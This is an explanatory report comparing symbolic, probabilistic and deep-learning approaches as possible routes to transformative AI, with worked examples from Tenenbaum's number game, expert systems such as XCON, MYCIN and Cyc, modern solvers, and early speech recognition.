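# Deep learning, symbolic AI and probabilistic AI as routes to transformative AI

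## What transformative AI means, and how the three approaches work

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Of the many approaches to building intelligent machines, three dominate the argument over what could bring about such a change. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules, logic or search to symbols that people can read, such as words, equations or the positions of chess pieces. Probabilistic AI uses an explicit model of how data arise and reasons back from the data with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. Deep learning trains neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple numerical units, by adjusting the connections between the units until the output improves. Hybrid systems join a neural network to an explicit symbolic or probabilistic part. Large language models (LLMs),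 the networks behind today's chatbots, come from deep learning, although the products that companies build around them often contain explicit parts too.

### Degrees of transformation

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) shortly before it made the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added three more detailed tests, any one of which is enough. The first is met if AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. The second is met if AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in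 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The third is met if a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Transformative AI does not have to think like a person or do everything a person can. Karnofsky's examples include systems that read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments but remain poor at much else. A technique that works only in a few important sciences could therefore still lead to transformative AI.

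Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found the comparison with the industrial revolution too vague and proposed three levels of transformation. At each level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Narrowly transformative AI changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI, the middle level, changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, typically with a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

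Karnofsky uses "transformative" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative", and this report uses his stricter sense. AI as useful as electricity would not meet it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that no single invention clearly caused the agricultural or the industrial revolution, and that clusters of technologies seem to have caused them. There may likewise be no single technique that leads to transformative AI.

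### One puzzle, three programs

The number game shows how the approaches differ. A hidden rule accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others belong. Tenenbaum used the game to study human learning in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), where eight people rated 30 test numbers for each set of examples. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. That answer does not follow logically from the examples, which also fit the rules "even numbers", "numbers under 80", and "powers of two other than 4 and 32".

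When people were shown only 16, they hedged. They rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. When shown 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted nearby numbers and were more doubtful about numbers further away. A good account of the game has to explain the hedging as well as the confident leap to a rule.

A symbolic program needs a language of rules, which its programmer builds from basic terms, such as "even", "prime", "power of k" and "between a and b", and ways to combine them, such as "and" and "except". The program generates rules, starting with the shortest, and tests each on the examples. "Prime" fails at 16, "multiple of 4" fails at 2, and "square" fails at 8. The program selects the shortest rule that fits every example. Computer scientists call this kind of search "program synthesis", because such a rule is a small program that reproduces the examples.

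Choosing the shortest rule can fail because a rule's length depends on the language's vocabulary. If the language has one word for "even" but needs two for "power of two", the shortest rule that fits the examples is "even", and the program accepts 10, which people reject. The programmer can make the program prefer the rule that covers the fewest numbers, but then it chooses "powers of two except 4 and 32" over "powers of two", so someone has to decide how to weigh brevity against precision. The program gives a rule that anyone can read and check, but no measure of doubt, and it still picks a single rule when 16 is the only example.

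A Bayesian program keeps all the surviving rules and divides its belief among them. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability p(h), which holds before the examples X arrive, and a likelihood p(X | h), the probability of seeing those examples if h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the examples are in:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

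The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis, so the posteriors add up to 1. If the examples are drawn at random from the true set, a set with |h| members yields any particular sequence of n examples with probability (1/|h|)ⁿ. The range contains six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers. A single 16 therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and all four examples together favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the rule were "even", four random draws would be unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

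The program then multiplies by the ratio of the priors, which depend on a person's judgement. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers exactly the four examples, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times that of "powers of two". Only a low prior can offset that advantage. Tenenbaum left such rules off his list, which amounts to giving them a prior of zero. His 5,083 hypotheses were familiar mathematical properties and every interval of consecutive numbers. He gave half of the prior to each group, spreading it evenly over the mathematical properties and favouring intervals of medium length. A classroom version from the Gureckis Lab gives the mathematical group two thirds by default, and Bayes' rule does not determine which split is right.

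To judge whether a new number belongs, the program adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. A simplified game might have only two hypotheses, "powers of two" and "even numbers", equally likely at the start. The chance that 10 belongs is then about 11 percent after the single example 16, and about 0.02 percent after all four examples. The program makes a tentative judgment from one example and a nearly certain one from four, using the same kind of reasoning for both.

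Tenenbaum tested the model by ablation, comparing the full version with two versions that each lacked one part. The full model had an R² of 0.91, meaning it accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Removing the size principle lowered R² to 0.74, and removing the averaging over hypotheses, so that the model used only the most specific rule, lowered it to 0.47. With only eight participants and two adjustable parameters, the exact figures are not very reliable, but the reduced versions failed where the theory predicts. The version without the size principle could not sharpen its answers after several examples, and the version without averaging was too conservative after a single example.

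A neural network starts with no list of rules. Its designer supplies a large number of solved games, each with some examples, a candidate number and the right answer. The network turns the numbers into vectors (lists of activity values) and passes them through its layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activities below it and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the last unit gives a probability p that the candidate belongs. A loss function measures the error. When the right answer is "yes", a common choice is L = −ln p, which is zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. Gradient descent then changes every weight w a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

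w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

One step is easy to do by hand. Say the candidate is 32, which belongs, and the last unit receives activities of 1.0 and 0.5 through weights of 0.2 and −0.4. The weighted sum z is 0, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this into p = 0.5, which means even odds that 32 belongs. For this loss, the gradient for each weight is (p − 1) times the activity it multiplies, so the gradients are −0.5 and −0.25. With η = 0.1, the weights move to 0.25 and −0.375. The sum rises to 0.0625, p rises to about 0.516, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.662. Backpropagation, the chain rule of calculus applied layer by layer, computes the corresponding changes for the earlier weights. Training repeats this step on randomly chosen games, perhaps millions of times.

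*Deep Learning for AI*, the 2021 Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, calls it very surprising that such a simple procedure works so well with large datasets and a great deal of computation. It explains this partly by how networks use vectors to represent things. In the logical tradition, a symbol has no meaningful internal structure, and its meaning depends on its relations to other symbols. A network instead learns similar vectors for similar things. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are close together, most of what the network learns about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule.

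The network also depends on human judgement, in the choice of training games. Suppose the designer draws those games from Tenenbaum's own prior. The expected loss is lowest when p matches the true frequency with which such a candidate belongs, and that frequency is the Bayesian average. A large enough network with enough training would therefore come close to the Bayesian program's answers without containing any list of hypotheses. It still would not be probabilistic AI, because nobody has written down a model of how the data arise. The same is true of an LLM, even though it assigns probabilities to the next word. The two approaches also differ in practice, because the written rule "power of two" works unchanged for numbers up to a million, while there is no guarantee that a network trained on numbers up to 100 will do the same. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) bases much of its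 case for combining neural networks with symbolic AI on this property of general rules.

### Ways of combining them

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic AI. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the possible combinations into six types in *The Third AI Summer* (2022).

1. A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, with only vectors in between. An LLM translating a sentence is a case.
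2. A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searches a tree of possible moves and uses networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions.
3. A network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a separate reasoner. With DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic language, a network can read handwritten digits while a logical rule adds them up.
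4. A symbolic program generates the training material, and a network learns from it. Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a network in this way to solve integrals and differential equations.
5. The designer builds logical rules into the network's structure or its loss function. Logic Tensor Networks give logical formulas degrees of truth, which gradient descent can then increase.
6. A network is in charge and calls a symbolic reasoner in the course of its own work. The nearest present-day example is an LLM that hands a scheduling problem to a solver, a program that searches exactly for an answer satisfying stated constraints.

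*Neurosymbolic AI*, a 2026 TU Wien tutorial, describes the principle behind this last arrangement as letting the LLM propose and the solver check. Kautz's later work follows a similar approach. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which presents a project on giving LLMs formal reasoning tools, lists his 2025 article *Tools Are All You Need*.

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025) uses a narrower definition than Kautz, applying "neuro-symbolic" only to networks that work with solvers, logical rules or similar explicit structures. This excludes the plain LLM, Kautz's first type. Researchers still dispute whether an LLM with added tools qualifies.

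### Four claims that people confuse

Much of the argument over methods goes wrong because one side defends a claim that the other is not attacking.

One claim is that deep learning will reach transformative AI by itself, without explicit reasoning machinery. Bengio and colleagues lean this way. They want networks that reason step by step and handle abstract variables while still working with vectors and gradients. This is a weaker claim than "scaling is all you need", the view that existing designs only have to grow. In the same lecture, they said that scaling alone would not overcome the deficiencies of current systems.

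A more modest claim is that deep learning is the main part of a system that also has explicit parts. This is hard to deny as a description of current practice. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of leading models already rely on solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both when a model runs and as a source of training signal. The use in training is easy to overlook, because a network that answers without any tools may still have gained part of its skill from a verifier, a procedure that checks proposed answers.

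Others hold that explicit symbolic or probabilistic machinery must be at the core of the system, so adding a tool such as a calculator to a chatbot would not be enough. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that reliable answers about the world require a model of the world, and that neurosymbolic methods can provide one, so these methods are probably necessary. D'Avila Garcez proposes a cycle in which a system extracts rules from a partly trained network, reasons over them, and uses the results to train the network further.

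Finally, the decisive method may not exist yet. In 2016, Karnofsky thought it quite possible that different fields and intellectual traditions would solve the remaining problems. This possibility is compatible with the demand for an explicit core, and Belle and Marcus say that neurosymbolic AI is not sufficient on its own.

These claims need different evidence. If a network with no explicit part solves a task, that counts against the need for an explicit core, at least on that task. A hybrid's success does not refute the claim that deep learning suffices, because a plain network might have done just as well. Testing whether the hybrid needs its explicit part requires removing that part and seeing what the system can no longer do. If the explicit part also shaped the training, removing it afterwards is not a conclusive test.

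### What to ask of each case

When comparing different methods on the same task, we should first establish what people wrote by hand and what the system learned. In Tenenbaum's model, people wrote nearly everything, including the hypotheses, the prior and the assumption of random sampling, and the program only weighed the hypotheses.

The approaches differ in how much computation they need and how they can use it. Checking 5,083 hypotheses is trivial, but if any two can be combined with "or", there are nearly 13 million pairs to check. Marra and colleagues note that exact probabilistic inference over logical formulas can become intractable, and that approximations may sacrifice accuracy or guarantees. A neural network's designer can use extra computation to train a larger model, to train for longer, or, more recently, to let the trained model reason or search for longer, which is called test-time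 compute. How much the extra computation helps varies by task.

Tenenbaum applied the same equations to word learning, where people saw pictures of a "blicket" and picked out others, and R² reached 0.98. But the system's knowledge from the earlier task did not transfer, so he first had to build a new set of hypotheses from people's judgements of similarity.

A proof or a satisfied constraint guarantees only the formal statement, under the conditions assumed, and that statement may not match what the user meant. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The system may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still satisfy every rule, because the correct action is to stop in both cases. If the same classifier is used in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, the mistake could kill a pedestrian.

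The last question, and the one Karnofsky's definition depends on, is what economic or scientific effect followed. The number game has influenced the study of human learning but has not automated any jobs. Delvecchio and colleagues surveyed neurosymbolic research from 2017 to 2024 and found a trend towards toy tasks designed around the strengths of the method being tested, which they judged unsuitable for comparisons. Any method's success on tasks chosen by its inventors warrants the same suspicion.

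## Expert systems and Cyc

Expert systems are symbolic programs that do a specialist's job by applying rules that the specialist helped to write. They were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s and were built for tasks that companies and hospitals already paid people to do. Cyc, begun in 1984, was an attempt to extend the method from single jobs to everything people take for granted about the world.

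### Rules that configure a computer

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1 for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers ordered Digital's VAX-11/780 as a list of parts, and R1 checked that the list was complete and worked out where each part went. McDermott (1980) counted about 420 possible components, with around eight relevant properties each. Much of the knowledge of how they fitted together existed only in the heads of Digital's experts. McDermott extracted 480 rules from them, and by 1980 the program had 772.

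Suppose a customer orders nine disk drives and three adaptors. One adaptor is for a massbus, a channel that connects disk and tape drives to the processor, and two are for unibuses, which connect other equipment. R1's constraints complete the order in three steps.

1. A massbus can take at most eight drives. The order has nine, so the program adds a second massbus adaptor.
2. A machine with more than three adaptors needs an expansion cabinet. This one now has four, so the program adds a cabinet.
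3. If a drive has no massbus yet, and some massbus already has a drive and room for more, the program assigns the drive to that massbus. It repeats this step until every drive has a place.

No rule says that nine drives require a cabinet. That conclusion follows from the first two steps, and a salesperson could easily miss it.

The program kept a description of the order and of the partly assembled machine in a working memory. In each cycle, which took about 150 milliseconds, it found the rules whose conditions matched this description, picked one and carried out its action. A rule for a special case took precedence over a more general one. McDermott stressed that this involved little search, because the rules were enough to determine the next action at almost every step. The exception was fitting circuit boards into boxes, where R1 tried the ideal sequence, then less ideal ones, and finally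 added another box.

Digital put the program to work in 1980 and renamed it XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. The most often quoted savings are $25 million a year, though some accounts give $40 million. Both figures appear to be Digital's own estimates rather than the findings of an outside audit. They include the value of happier customers, which is much harder to estimate than the savings from faster assembly and fewer free replacement parts.

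McDermott had thought it "quite easy" to refine and extend the program's knowledge. But seven years later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that changing them was becoming harder. About half the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The difficulty probably came partly from how the rules interact, since someone adding a rule for a special case can pre-empt an old rule without having looked at it. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

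### MYCIN against the physicians

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, advised on which antibiotics to give a patient before the laboratory had identified the infection, a question on which experts disagreed. Its rules connected clinical findings with likely organisms. For instance, a week of headaches before admission counted as evidence of tuberculous meningitis.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases and made sure they included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. Seven Stanford physicians and a medical student wrote prescriptions from the same case summaries that MYCIN received, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated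 all ten prescriptions for each case. The specialists saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (range) | 34–50 | 3–5 | 0–1 |
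| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The statistical test shows that the ten prescribers differed, not that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The more persuasive result is that MYCIN covered every treatable organism without prescribing drugs indiscriminately. The physicians who treated the patients also covered every organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

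This was a test of MYCIN's advice on paper, after people had already examined the patients and summarised the findings. Nobody measured whether the advice made patients better. Yu and colleagues left open whether physicians would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. It is good evidence that a few hundred written rules can equal expert judgement within a narrow field, but it gives little evidence that doing so changes the field.

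### Writing down common sense

Doug Lenat, who founded Cyc, liked to tell a story about a medical expert system that diagnosed his rusty car with measles. He had entered the reddish spots as a symptom, and the program had no rule stating that cars do not catch diseases. Lenat concluded that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and that people would have to write that knowledge down.

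Lenat's plan had three stages. People would first enter enough knowledge by hand for the program to understand ordinary text. The program would then learn by reading and by talking with people. Once it reached the limits of human knowledge, it would run its own experiments. A program at this last stage would meet Karnofsky's test of AI that does the work of scientists. In 1985 Lenat's team estimated that the first stage would take about 150 person-years and finish in 1993.

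The team began by encoding encyclopaedia articles but soon decided that the more important knowledge was what an encyclopaedia leaves out. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995 the team had put a person-century of work into about 100,000 concepts and a million such statements.

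Cyc stores its knowledge as assertions written in a logical language called CycL. Each assertion consists of a relation and the things it relates. From "Socrates is a human" and "all humans are mortal", Cyc derives that Socrates is mortal. Many assertions hold only by default. For example, a bird can fly unless a more specific fact, such as its being a penguin, overrides the rule.

Every assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's developers call a microtheory. "Socrates is alive" is true in the context of 450 BC and false in the context of 1995, so Cyc can hold both the statement and its negation without contradiction. Similarly, Christian and Islamic doctrines about Jesus can go in separate contexts under a shared one that contains what the two religions have in common. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to pick the right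 one for a new assertion.

CycL is a higher-order logic, so it can express statements about statements and relations as well as about objects. People constantly make statements of this kind, as in "she knew that he meant to upset her". However, no computer procedure can derive everything that follows from statements in such a language. Lenat gave up completeness and sought speed through specialised inference modules, of which Cyc eventually had more than 1,100.

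One such module might handle categories that exclude each other. Given that Rex is a spaniel, that spaniels are dogs and that no dog is a cat, it concludes that Rex is not a cat. It follows only category links and ignores the millions of other assertions. The modules post partial results in a shared workspace, where other modules can use them. Developers often built a new module after Cyc ran out of time on a problem. They asked a human expert how to solve it quickly and coded the expert's shortcut.

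Gaps in Cyc's knowledge base produced strange errors. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. It had an assertion that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had added that a statue has to keep its shape.

### What Cyc cost and who bought it

Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, after some 2,000 person-years of work and at a cost of about $200 million. In *CYC-O*, a 1994 Wired interview, Lenat said his estimate of the number of rules needed had risen from one million to four million because "we drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are." He said Cyc would then need another 20 to 40 million pieces of ordinary textbook and newspaper knowledge over the next decade.

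Lenat moved the project into a company, Cycorp, in 1995, and government agencies provided about half its income for much of the following decade. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he presented Cyc as essentially finished and ready for commercial use. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the customers, for work on terrorism, insider trading and databases.

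The Cleveland Clinic's system is one of the few Cyc applications with a detailed public description. A researcher typed a question about heart patients in restricted English, chose among Cyc's suggested interpretations and received the matching records. Lenat later said the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but 95 percent of the assertions used in answering questions were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful well beyond its original purpose. But Cycorp never published a comparison with an ordinary database system built for the same job, so outsiders cannot tell how much that knowledge improved the answers.

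Lenat died in 2023. As of 2025, Cycorp was still selling systems for managing company data and expertise, a business close to that of Oracle or IBM. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, Cycorp described itself as the last surviving large company of its kind. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later joined Google, told Stanford Magazine that most people have encountered techniques rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context.

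### Why it did not start learning

The usual explanation is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck: experts cannot easily say what they know, and turning it into rules is slow. Cyc supports a modified version of this explanation. Entering knowledge by hand was laborious but possible, and the team did it for almost 40 years, but the program never reached the point where it could take over. Cyc had about 10,000 assertions per person-year of work by 1995 and about 15,000 by the early 2020s. The increase should have been enormous if Cyc had begun to learn by reading.

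Lenat wanted people to enter a large amount of common sense into Cyc first because he thought a machine would need it to read. In 2006, Cycorp's automatic method for turning English into CycL produced correct sentences only about half the time. LLMs later became far better at handling ordinary English without any hand-written store of common sense. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) accepted that LLMs were often better than Cyc at this and proposed combining the two in a hybrid system. The proposal is reasonable, but it gives up Lenat's original claim that a machine could not learn language without starting from a large body of hand-written knowledge.

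Another explanation is that search grows too fast. If ten assertions could apply at each step of an argument, there are a million possible six-step arguments. Wolfram (2023) writes in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that Lenat at first thought finding correct inferences was the main problem. Cyc's most general inference engine became so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and the developers turned it off in 2010. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc can nevertheless reason in higher-order logic in real time. The specialised modules may well have made that possible for the questions customers asked, but people had to write those modules too, so the search problem had partly become another knowledge-acquisition problem.

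More money might have produced more assertions for Cyc, but nothing in the record suggests that it would have produced a program that learned by reading. Cyc's defenders can argue that the project was too small or never finished. Its $200 million over four decades is modest, and in 2005 Lenat said that perhaps half of the company's funding advanced the work he wanted to do. But the project used more than ten times the labour first planned, and Lenat also said that his team had overcome the technical obstacles by 1990 and that the work was largely done by 2016.

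The better defence of Cyc is that it was a closed system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this is why it had little influence on AI research. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic methods, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc's abilities. Other researchers therefore had little to build on and no way to tell which parts worked. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues still want a comprehensive store of knowledge like the one Lenat set out to build, but as a shared effort. Such a resource could be useful to an LLM, but Cyc's history gives little reason to expect it to produce general intelligence by itself.

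### The symbolic methods that became infrastructure

While Cyc was growing, other symbolic programs improved enormously because they were built for much narrower tasks. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies which ones caused it and adds a constraint that rules out that combination for the rest of the search. Mathematicians use SAT solvers to settle some combinatorial questions, but most applications are in engineering, such as checking chip designs.

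Mixed-integer optimisation handles problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Grid operators in the United States use it to decide which power stations to run the next day. Each station gets a variable that is 1 if it runs and 0 if it does not, and the constraints require the stations to supply enough electricity without overloading the lines. The solver first allows fractions, such as running half a station. No real schedule can cost less than the best solution to this easier problem. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, one in which station A runs and one in which it does not, and repeats the process for other stations. It can discard a case as soon as the lowest possible cost in that case exceeds the cost of a schedule already found. When no cases are left to check, the cheapest schedule found is proven to be the cheapest possible.

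Better hardware explains only part of the progress. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran modern SAT solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern computers. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, which suggests that algorithms contributed about as much as hardware over those two decades.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial solvers for mixed-integer problems doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on a benchmark of 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. That rate amounts to a total gain of almost 700,000 times. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), drawing partly on work by Koch and colleagues, puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at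 between a thousand and a million times. That range is wide because results depend heavily on which problems researchers choose and how long they let the old solvers run.

Developers achieved these gains by adding one technique after another. Because a solver works on any problem in the right form, an improvement made for airlines could also help a power company. XCON's developers lacked this advantage, since a better rule for placing disk drives was useless outside Digital. People still have to write the constraints for each new application, and if an engineer leaves out a power line, the solver will optimize the schedule for a grid without that line. But the engineer has to describe only one grid, while Cyc's developers had to prepare for any question anyone might ask.

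## Speech recognition and translation

Speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text, tests how well a method copes with uncertainty. Nobody can specify the sound of a word exactly, because people pronounce it differently, run it into the words around it and talk over background noise. Symbolic, probabilistic and neural systems have each led the field in turn, and machine translation went through much the same sequence.

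### The rule-based systems of the 1970s

Between 1971 and 1976 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded several groups to build systems that could understand continuous speech. It wanted them to handle a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of AI abstracts. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe it in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* as a set of independent programs, each with a condition and an action, much like R1's rules. The programs posted guesses about syllables, words and phrases, each scored from 0 to 100, in a shared store called the blackboard. A scheduler chose which program to run next.

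The question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" went through the system like this:

1. One program cut the recording into short segments and compared each with 98 stored sound patterns.
2. Other programs grouped the segments into types of syllable and looked up words containing them, typically about 50 candidates per syllable.
3. The system then looked for short sequences of words it could be fairly sure of, and found "and Feldman" at the end.
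4. The grammar allowed 100 words before "and Feldman". A check against the recording eliminated 76 of them, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest among the rest.
5. The system extended this phrase leftwards and joined it to "are any", which it had found at the start.

The grammar used categories such as "author" and "year" in place of "noun", so it excluded many grammatical English sentences that made no sense as queries. The scores were less dependable. After "are", the name "Reddy" scored 85, while the correct word, "any", scored only 65. Hearsay-II recovered in this case, but to save time it had to discard most guesses early, sometimes including the right one.

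DARPA's final tests, in 1976, gave these results:

| System | Test sentences | Average number of words the grammar allowed next | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 33 or 46, depending on the grammar | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM | 124 | 196 | 56% |
| SDC | 54 | 105 | 76% |

HWIM and SDC had looser grammars, which made their tasks harder. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon, are directly comparable.

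Harpy's compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes, instead of having independent programs pass guesses to each other. Every route through the network was a permitted way of saying a permitted sentence. Harpy followed many routes at once and dropped one only when its score fell well behind the best. Erman and colleagues attributed its greater accuracy to this wider search, better rules for word boundaries and more tuning. Harpy's knowledge was still hand-written, but *The Harpy speech recognition system* traces the network design partly to an earlier program, Dragon. Dragon's network included probabilities for moving from one node to the next, which Harpy left out.

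### The noisy channel

James Baker built Dragon as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, while a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek was developing a similar approach. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes recognition as decoding a message sent through a noisy channel. The speaker has some words W in mind, and the voice, the room and the microphone turn them into audio A. The recogniser looks for the words that are most probable given the audio. By Bayes' rule, that probability is P(A | W) P(W) / P(A), and since P(A) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser can ignore it:

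Ŵ = argmax P(A | W) P(W)

Here argmax means the W that makes the product largest. P(A | W), the acoustic model, is the probability that a speaker saying W would produce this audio. P(W), the language model, is the probability that a speaker would say W.

Suppose the candidates are "two ships were in port" and "two chips were in port", and the speaker's "sh" was a little sharp. The acoustic model gives 0.006 for "chips" and 0.004 for "ships". (Real values are far smaller.) The language model gives one in a million for the sentence about chips and 40 in a million for the one about ships. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.000000006 for "chips" and 0.00000016 for "ships", so "ships" is favored by about 27 to 1, although "chips" matched the sound better.

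The acoustic model has to allow for people speaking at different speeds. A hidden Markov model (HMM) does this by representing a word as a chain of states, with one or more for each sound. At each time step the model either stays in its current state or moves on, with fixed probabilities. Each state has its own probabilities of producing various acoustic signals. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the audio.

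A model of the start of "ships" might have one state for "sh" and one for the vowel. The "sh" state produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a hum with probability 0.2, while the vowel state produces a hiss with probability 0.1 and a hum with probability 0.9. Staying in a state and moving on both have probability 0.5. If the audio is hiss, hiss, hum, the route that moves to the vowel at the third step has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144, and the route that moves at the second step has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.018. The more probable route also shows where one sound ends and the next begins. With a slower speaker, the model would stay in the first state for longer.

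A recogniser can find the best route through a long recording without listing the enormous number of possible routes. What happens next depends only on the current state, so the recogniser needs to keep only the best route to each state at each moment. *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Baker, 1975) used this shortcut to search every permitted sentence, pronunciation and timing without the risk, present in Hearsay-II, of discarding the right answer early. Two equations described the whole recognition process.

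In early tests, a simplified version of Dragon recognised only 49 percent of 102 utterances and 83 percent of the individual words, with vocabularies of 24 to 194 words. Jelinek later called Dragon clearly the best recogniser of the DARPA project. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but Harpy's 5 percent error with a vocabulary of 1,011 words makes his claim hard to believe.

### Counting words instead of writing a grammar

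The probabilistic approach became much more useful when researchers gave up artificial grammars. In about 1978, IBM's group set out to recognise sentences from the company's own correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The group estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it, by counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, in a large body of text. If "ships were" occurs 200 times and "in" follows 30 times, the estimated probability of "in" is 0.15.

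Many perfectly good trigrams never occur in the training text, and an estimate of zero would make the recogniser reject any sentence containing one. IBM therefore mixed the trigram frequency with the frequency of the word after one preceding word and its frequency overall:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The weights λ add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word gets a probability of 0.0061 when it has never followed this pair but follows the second word 2 percent of the time and makes up 0.1 percent of the text.

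By 1984 IBM had a dictation system that worked in real time. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984) reports that the system typically got more than 94 percent of the words in its vocabulary right in tests with five speakers. Users had to pause between words, and the system needed training on each person's voice.

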